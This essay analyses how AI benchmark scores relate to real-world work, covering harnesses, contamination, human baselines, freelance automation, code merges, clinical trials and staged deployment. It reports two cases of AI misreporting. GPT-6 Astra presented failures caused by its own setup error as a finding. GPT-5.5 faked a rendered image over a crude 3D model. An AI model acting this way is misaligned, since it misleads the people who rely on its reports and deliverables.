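A harness can matter more than the choice of model. The largest recent example comes from outside the professions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games with no instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model with two harnesses:

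| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The run with the Provider Adapter scored 99.9% and cost $18,817, while the Standard run scored 62.7% and cost $26,098.

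EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score. Both figures are correct. The Standard harness is the fairer way to compare companies' models because it gives them all the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to what Astra can do with the features OpenAI built for it. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score from the Standard harness would therefore be a mistake. A hospital that builds its own software around a model also has to check whether that software preserves the reasoning, or it may get performance closer to the lower figure.

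The harness also affects scores on professional tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on computer tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.4 passed 20.5% of the tasks in the OpenClaw harness and 7.2% in OpenAI's Codex. The newer GPT-5.5 varied much less, from 19.1% to 24.0% across five harnesses, and scored highest in Codex. Sun and colleagues estimate that, among well-engineered systems, the choice of model makes about three times as much difference as the choice of harness.

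Reasoning effort can also change a score, though a leaderboard may mention it only in small print. On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon got perfect records on 63.1% of families at low effort and 80.5% at high effort. The share rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Gemini 4 Neon did equally well at both settings, so testers can't apply a standard correction for effort.

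### Contamination

As a test gets older, its questions spread and can enter a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it can raise a score without making the model better at the work. OpenAI found signs of it on SWE-bench Verified.

Contamination is hard to measure without access to a model's training data. Lasik and colleagues applied a quiz method, which estimates how much of an exam a model has seen, to Polish exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimate was about 18% for the 2015 exam and between 13.5% and 18% for the 2026 exam. Llama 3.3 came out before 2026, so it can't have been trained on the 2026 exam, and that estimate must be a false positive. The 2015 estimate is hardly any higher, which suggests that contamination had little effect on the Polish results. However, the method checks only whether a model has seen the questions, and memorised answers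 would matter more.

Agents with web access can come across the test material during the test. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam, and it puts a badge on agents whose developers say they filter out such pages.

One way to look for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. Mercor has done this for BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists these scores:

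| Model | Original BrowseComp | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.3% | 47.2% |

Five models that scored within about 6 points of each other are now spread over 26 points, and their order has changed. Contamination would produce this pattern, but harder questions would have much the same effect. Mercor also sells expert-written tasks, so it benefits from showing that public ones are no longer useful. Running both versions on a model that predates BrowseComp would help separate the two explanations. If that model's score also fell by 20 points, harder questions would explain the drop.

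Test developers usually guard against leaked questions by keeping most of the test private. Sun and colleagues published only about 150 of their 1,490 tasks and plan to rotate private ones into the public set over time. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions, chosen to rank models almost exactly as the full set does. Keeping questions private makes a test harder for outsiders to check, and it doesn't fully prevent leaks, since testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to the company's servers.

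### Saturation

A test eventually becomes too easy, even if its questions never leak. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, which is less than two years old, among its "legacy" evaluations. Artificial Analysis has replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its main index with a version called HLE-Diamond.

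Small differences between scores near the top of the scale come mostly from noise and faulty answer keys. The usual response is to write a harder test, but it can also help to count a question as correct only if the model gets it right on every attempt. On the same questions from Humanity's First Exam, the five best models are about 2 points apart on single attempts and 12 points apart under this stricter rule. Requiring consistency also avoids a drawback of harder tasks, which move a benchmark away from everyday work.

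### How fast two benchmarks aged

Agents' Last Exam and APEX-Agents both appeared in 2026 with a best score of 24.0%, and both scores are now out of date.

Sun and colleagues launched Agents' Last Exam in June. Its tasks come from projects that professionals had already completed, and code checks the results wherever possible. GPT-5.5 in Codex had the best score. No agent passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks.

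Later in the year, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 38.2% on the first version, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard. The current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, has Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9%. That looks like steady progress from 24% to 46%, but part of the rise comes from the change of version. Two models appear on both leaderboards:

| Model | First version, 147 tasks | Version 1.1, 122 tasks |
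|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% (about 56 tasks) | 43.4% (about 53 tasks) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% (about 50 tasks) | 42.6% (about 52 tasks) |

Each model passed nearly the same number of tasks on both versions, but the new version has fewer tasks. It may have dropped mainly tasks that both models failed. Whatever the reason, 5 to 8 points of the increase don't come from better models. The remaining rise, from 24% to about 38% on roughly the same tasks, is still large for a few months.

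The benchmark also covers some professions thinly. Version 1.1 has 19 tasks each in health and business but only two in law, one of which is to calculate legal fees from a billing register, so a law firm can learn almost nothing about legal work from the overall score of 45.9%.

Scores on APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, rose faster. In Mercor's launch paper in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash ranked first with 24.0%. Mercor now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points, on version 1.1 of the dataset. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes the benchmark's grading as strictly pass or fail, against private rubrics.

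A rise of 51 points is far too large to be chance, and tasks that took professionals hours are hard to pass by luck. The rise is good evidence that models with suitable software can now complete many assignments that they couldn't complete in January. But strict grading exaggerates the speed of the change. If each task has 20 criteria, a model must meet all of them, and its errors are independent, then a pass rate of 24.0% means that it meets each criterion 93.1% of the time, and 75.5% means 98.6%. In this example, the pass rate triples while the share of criteria met rises by less than 6 points, although only a fifth as many errors remain to be corrected.

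A high score on hard tasks also does not guarantee consistency on easy ones. Sonnet 5.5, the leader on APEX-Agents, got perfect records on only 67.6% of the families in Humanity's First Exam, which put it 11th of 18 models.

Factors other than general ability could have contributed to the rise on APEX-Agents. Developers may have trained on similar practice tasks, harnesses have improved, and Mercor has revised the dataset. The effect of the revision is the easiest to check. Running Gemini 3 Flash on version 1.1, with its original harness and settings, would show how many of the 51 points come from the new version.

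## Whether scores predict performance in real work

Claude Sonnet 5.5 passes about three-quarters of the banking, consulting and legal assignments in APEX-Agents. A bank deciding how much of its analysts' work to give the model also needs to know whether the test measures the abilities that work requires, and whether models that do well on the test also do well in a bank.

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. The evidence comes mostly from the test itself and from its relation to other tests. The tasks should cover the whole ability, and irrelevant details such as filenames shouldn't affect the score. Scores on two legal drafting benchmarks should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a chemistry benchmark.

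Predictive validity is how well benchmark scores predict performance outside the test, so measuring it requires data from real work. For example, a law firm could score ten models on a contracts benchmark, have each draft real contracts for three months, and compare the scores with the number of drafts that partners accepted without changes.

How accurately a benchmark measures a skill is separate from how well it predicts performance at work. A benchmark that measures drafting perfectly may predict little about performance in a job that consists mainly of finding out what clients want. A set of logic puzzles might predict quite well which model will draft the better contract, because the strongest models tend to be better at everything.

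A score can also predict which models will do better in real work without predicting how good their work will be. A firm can use such a score to choose between two models, but not to decide whether a model can work unsupervised.

### Separating ability from size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) proposes a way to estimate models' abilities from their scores on many benchmarks. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, argues that people care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on one test. Every test has flaws, such as wrong answer keys or leaked questions, but several tests together should give a better estimate than one.

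Larger models do better on nearly everything, so if researchers give tax questions, poems and logic puzzles to a mixture of small and large models, the three sets of scores will rise and fall together. Psychologists use latent factor models to look for common causes behind human test scores. When researchers apply these to language models' scores, they find one dominant factor that looks like general intelligence, but Kearns argues that it mostly reflects model size.

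Computer scientists have a different method, called observational scaling laws, which condenses a model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict its scores on other tasks. But the method does not account for measurement error, so those numbers can reflect the quirks of a particular test rather than an ability.

Kearns combines the two methods in what he calls the structured capabilities model. In simplified form, it has two steps:

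ability = effect of the model's size + strengths particular to that model

score = weight × ability + measurement error

Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, using tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The structured model fitted better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise needless complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. The structured model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling laws did.

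This work is useful for construct validity because it removes a misleading reason for benchmarks to agree with one another. But it predicted scores on other benchmark tasks, so it doesn't establish that any of the benchmarks predict performance at work. Combining tests also removes only the flaws that differ between them. If every legal benchmark gives the model a tidy set of facts, no average of their scores will measure how well it interviews a client.

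### Twelve accountants

Two studies from autumn 2026 compared models with professionals more directly, and they seem to contradict each other.

Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with about five and a half years' experience on average, to work on four simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). In each scenario, a company was closing its books at the end of the month, and the accountant had to search its files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

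The accountants averaged about 37% without AI. Their scores ranged from zero to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Mercor had meant to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model's perfect scores left no room for improvement.

The lead is recent. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass the accountants' average, in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%.

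Barton also puts the cost at $0.21 for each criterion that Opus 5 met and $10.35 for each one the accountants met, 49 times as much. Part of that gap comes from the accountants' low scores, because the calculation divides their wages by the number of criteria they met. If they had met every criterion in the same time, the cost would have been about $3.80 per criterion, still 18 times the model's.

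### Eleven tasks at Epoch

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

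*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores models by the share of rubric items their work met, using the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

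In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A new researcher might also set the limit too low, but drawing a conclusion from the failures is worse because it would mislead readers who trusted the report.

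*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported a further test of six models. None met the employee standard, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own index of general capability.

| | Mercor | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Four month-end closes | 11 tasks in five areas |
| Product | A table of figures | Graphics, reports, data tools, research designs |
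| Context | The company's files | About what a new employee gets |
| Comparison | 12 accountants working alone | What Epoch expects of its staff |
| Best result | 100% | 65% in October; no model met the standard in October or November |

### Why the two results differ

Weaker models can't be the reason, because Epoch tested some of the strongest available.

How well the task was specified is a better explanation, and Epoch's own results support it. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart even when given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one. A chart has no answer key, unlike the accountants' table, where each cell has a correct number.

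Models can still do poorly when the goal is clear but the method is left entirely open. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a machine-learning technique as effective as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved only 15% of that paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is a very demanding standard, since most people who look for a publishable innovation don't find one. On TasteVal, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than experts who had a fixed budget of chip time.

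The length of the work probably matters less. A longer job offers more chances to go wrong, and models tend to fail more often on software tasks that take people longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, success rates do not fall as jobs get longer. Models fail at some jobs that people can do quickly, such as transcribing music, while current models finish in minutes some jobs that would take a person hours.

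The judging also differed. Anyone with the right figures can mark a table, but Epoch had to decide whether it would accept a report or a graphic. An organisation may be especially demanding about the kind of work it does itself, though a model would have to meet that standard to replace its staff.

The largest difference may be in the standard. Epoch's pass mark is 100%, and all 12 accountants in Mercor's study would have failed it, since the best scored about 90%. Epoch compares the models with the quality it expects of its staff, who can presumably ask questions and revise a draft. A new employee with one attempt and no help might also fall short of 100%, and it would be worth testing a few.

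Mercor's 37% is also strangely low as a measure of how well accountants do their jobs, since these are licensed professionals and companies do manage to close their books. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. They had designed the original tasks to trip up models, with requirements that build on one another, so missing a single number could ruin the score. The accountants also didn't know the company and had no colleagues to ask.

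So the score is a poor guide to how these accountants perform at work, and there is no good reason to think it is a better guide to how Opus 5 would perform. It is good evidence that the model has a narrower but still valuable ability to search a complicated set of files, follow detailed instructions and miss nothing, much faster than a person can. Barton draws a similar conclusion and notes that the test left out talking to clients and deciding what to ask.

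Epoch's result is biased in the opposite direction. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The average therefore excludes the most direct evidence of usefulness in either study.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring finished work that somebody would pay for. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers. They include 3D models, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

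In one project, the client wants a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, delivered as a 3D model with photorealistic pictures in two colours of gold. In another, the client supplies a voice recording and wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

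That rate has risen very quickly:

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, at release in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the project counts are calculated from the percentages. US export controls had interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, so its rate was first reported as 16.1%. With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's rate is about 6 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain its lead.

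Changes to the harness account for some of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the set-up for Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. Running Opus 4.6 in the same set-up would show how much of the rise came from better models, although the distinction makes no difference to a client.

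Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, warns against reading 41.3% as the share of jobs that AI can take over. The index covers self-contained projects with a written brief, many of them design work. It provides little evidence about law or medicine and doesn't test negotiating the brief. Small projects also count as much as large ones, so 41.3% isn't the share of the $144,000 that an agent could have earned.

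Still, the index is a useful check on other benchmarks. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but its automation rate on the index was 6.3%. Both figures come from comparing the model's work with a professional's, so the gap must come mostly from the tasks and the test conditions. A design studio that relied on the GDPval score would have greatly overestimated how much of its work the model could do.

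### A judge that couldn't open the file

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the model's. The team set its threshold so that it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer ones:

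| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, the judge must have accepted at least one in eight of the projects that people rejected. The error rates measured on old models didn't carry over to new ones, which is the problem with shared calibration that Fiedler warned about. The judge ranked the models almost as people did (rank correlation 0.90), so people could still use it to track progress.

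One of GPT-5.5's projects helps explain the errors. An architecture client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. The judge has to open and inspect the 3D project to notice this, which requires the same computer skills that the agents lacked. If agents keep getting better at such software, judges built on them should improve too, but confirming this will require new human verdicts.

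### Code that passes its tests

The people who run a software project, called maintainers, decide whether to merge a change into it. They can reject working code if it is hard to read, breaks the project's conventions or will cause trouble later.

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked maintainers whether they would merge code changes that AI agents had written and that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified. The agents dated from mid-2024 to mid- or late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

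If that proportion held for a model scoring 60%, only about 30% of its attempts would produce code the project would use. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had found tests that fail good code, and METR's result shows that tests also pass code that isn't good enough. The two errors partly cancel in the total score, though not necessarily equally for every model.

METR doesn't regard this as a basic limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to read the reviewers' comments and try again, as a human developer would after a change is turned down. The study therefore measures how much review and correction the code would need, which a company would want to know before deciding how many reviewers to keep.

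FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an earlier version, in which the agent gets a copy of a real project and one reported problem. Hidden tests check whether the code works, and a rubric written by maintainers covers whether it breaks anything else, is clean, and follows the project's conventions.

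Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026. This score isn't comparable to METR's "roughly half", because METR counted only changes that had already passed the tests, while FrontierCode scores every attempt on problems chosen to be hard.

A rubric written in advance is also a prediction of what a maintainer would decide. Maintainers may object to something they didn't think to include in the rubric, or forgive a fault that it penalises. Epoch AI gives FrontierCode 1.1 the verdict "Not enough info" in its benchmark reviews. Sending maintainers a random sample of the changes, without telling them each change's score or author, would show how well the rubric predicts their decisions.

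### Comparing the order and the level

The scores Anthropic published with Fable 5.2 allow a small test of whether other benchmarks predict results on the Remote Labor Index. AA-Briefcase is a benchmark of general office work.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | AA-Briefcase (rubric) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 66.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 61.2% | 21.3% |
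| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 52.0% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 61.5% | 17.9% |

FrontierCode ranks the four models in the same order as the freelance projects do, although it tests only code. But Opus 5.5 and Astra are just one project apart on the freelance index, where Scale Labs lists them at 21.25 and 20.83, and that difference is too small to rank them. AA-Briefcase sounds more like general paid work, yet it puts Astra well behind Fable 5.1, even though Astra completed seven more of the freelance projects.

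Neither benchmark predicted how much Fable 5.2 would improve. Between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the AA-Briefcase score rose by less than 5 points, while the number of acceptable freelance projects rose from 43 to 99. This may be because a client needs the whole project to be right, so a small improvement in the model can raise the index a lot, as it can under strict grading on APEX-Agents. Four models from two companies are too few to establish a correlation, but a buyer could reasonably conclude that a benchmark's ranking of models carries over to real work better than its percentage scores do.

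### When patients use the model

All of these benchmarks test the model on its own. In medicine, a person usually has to describe the problem to the model and decide what to do with its answer.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Each person read medical scenarios written by doctors, then said what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

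| | Relevant condition named | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group at naming the condition or choosing the right course of action. When tested alone, the models chose the right course of action only a little more than half the time. They named the condition correctly in nearly every case, but the people using them failed to name it in most cases.

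Participants often left out details that mattered, and when a model did mention the right condition, they didn't always pick it out from the other suggestions. For example, if a woman asks about her sore knee without mentioning that she takes warfarin, the model can't account for the drug in its answer. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, but the results didn't predict how real people would do. Developers therefore can't rely on conversations between two models to reveal this kind of failure.

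The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or read the reply more carefully. Models have also improved a lot since 2024, and one that asks better questions could get much of the missing information. The percentages are out of date, but such trials are still useful because a benchmark that supplies all the facts can't measure whether a model obtains them.

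### When clinicians use it

A field study in Kenya found better results with one of the same models. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, followed 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some of the clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o, which checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. In a sample of visits reviewed by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

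OpenAI worked on the study with Penda, so it had an interest in the result. The reductions are relative. If clinicians without the tool made an error in 20 of every 100 visits, a 16% reduction would lower that to about 17. Fewer errors in the notes also don't guarantee that patients recover sooner.

GPT-4o had the same benchmark scores in Nairobi as in Britain, but the users and the design of the tool differed. In Nairobi, the clinician knew what to record, the software read the notes without waiting for a question, and a trained person could dismiss a bad warning. The British participants had to start the conversation, decide which facts were relevant and judge the reply. The Nairobi result is therefore weak evidence for a hospital that wants to offer a chatbot directly to patients, and the British result is not a good reason to give up on using a model to check doctors' notes.

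### Releasing a system in stages

A trial takes time to organise and may test an older version of the model than the one on sale. Another way to collect evidence is to use the system for real work under close supervision and relax the supervision as results come in.

Utah began a pilot of this kind in October 2026. It lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review (2026), describes three stages:

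1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

Patients in the pilot describe their skin in their own words and leave out whatever they would normally leave out. The pilot also sees the actual mix of people who seek treatment, so no benchmark designer has to guess it. In the first stage, the physician's approval protects the patient and provides an expert label for the system's decision. In the second stage, a bad prescription can reach a patient, but someone should find it soon afterwards. The pilot can also reveal problems that nobody would have thought to put in a rubric.

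The limits of the method come from the numbers. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. It comes to about 3/n.

| Cases without an error | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

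If the physician approved all of the first 100 prescriptions, the system could still be making a mistake with about three patients in every hundred. That error rate may be acceptable for a mild cream, but it wouldn't be for warfarin. By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 5 could have a failure rate of up to 14% on the study's four accounting scenarios, even though all 20 of its attempts were perfect.

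Rare but serious errors are even harder to find. If one patient in 1,000 had a dangerous reaction that the system should have foreseen, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such case among the first 500 patients. This is a good reason to begin with acne, where the worst mistakes do limited damage. It also means that success with acne wouldn't justify the same schedule for a more dangerous drug.

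The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every error. If the physician catches only four in five, a clean record over 100 patients is compatible with an error rate of 3.7%. People may also approve a reasonable-looking prescription too readily. Having the physician choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the system's choice would help measure this. It would also show how often two competent prescribers differ, which would make disagreements with the system easier to interpret.

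Weekly samples can detect a change in the system, such as a new version of the underlying model, but small ones do so slowly. Suppose a physician checks 25 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. The next sample would still have a 28% chance of containing no errors. Even at the old rate, about one sample in five would contain an error, so a single mistake wouldn't prove that anything had changed. It would be safer to check every prescription again for a while after each update.
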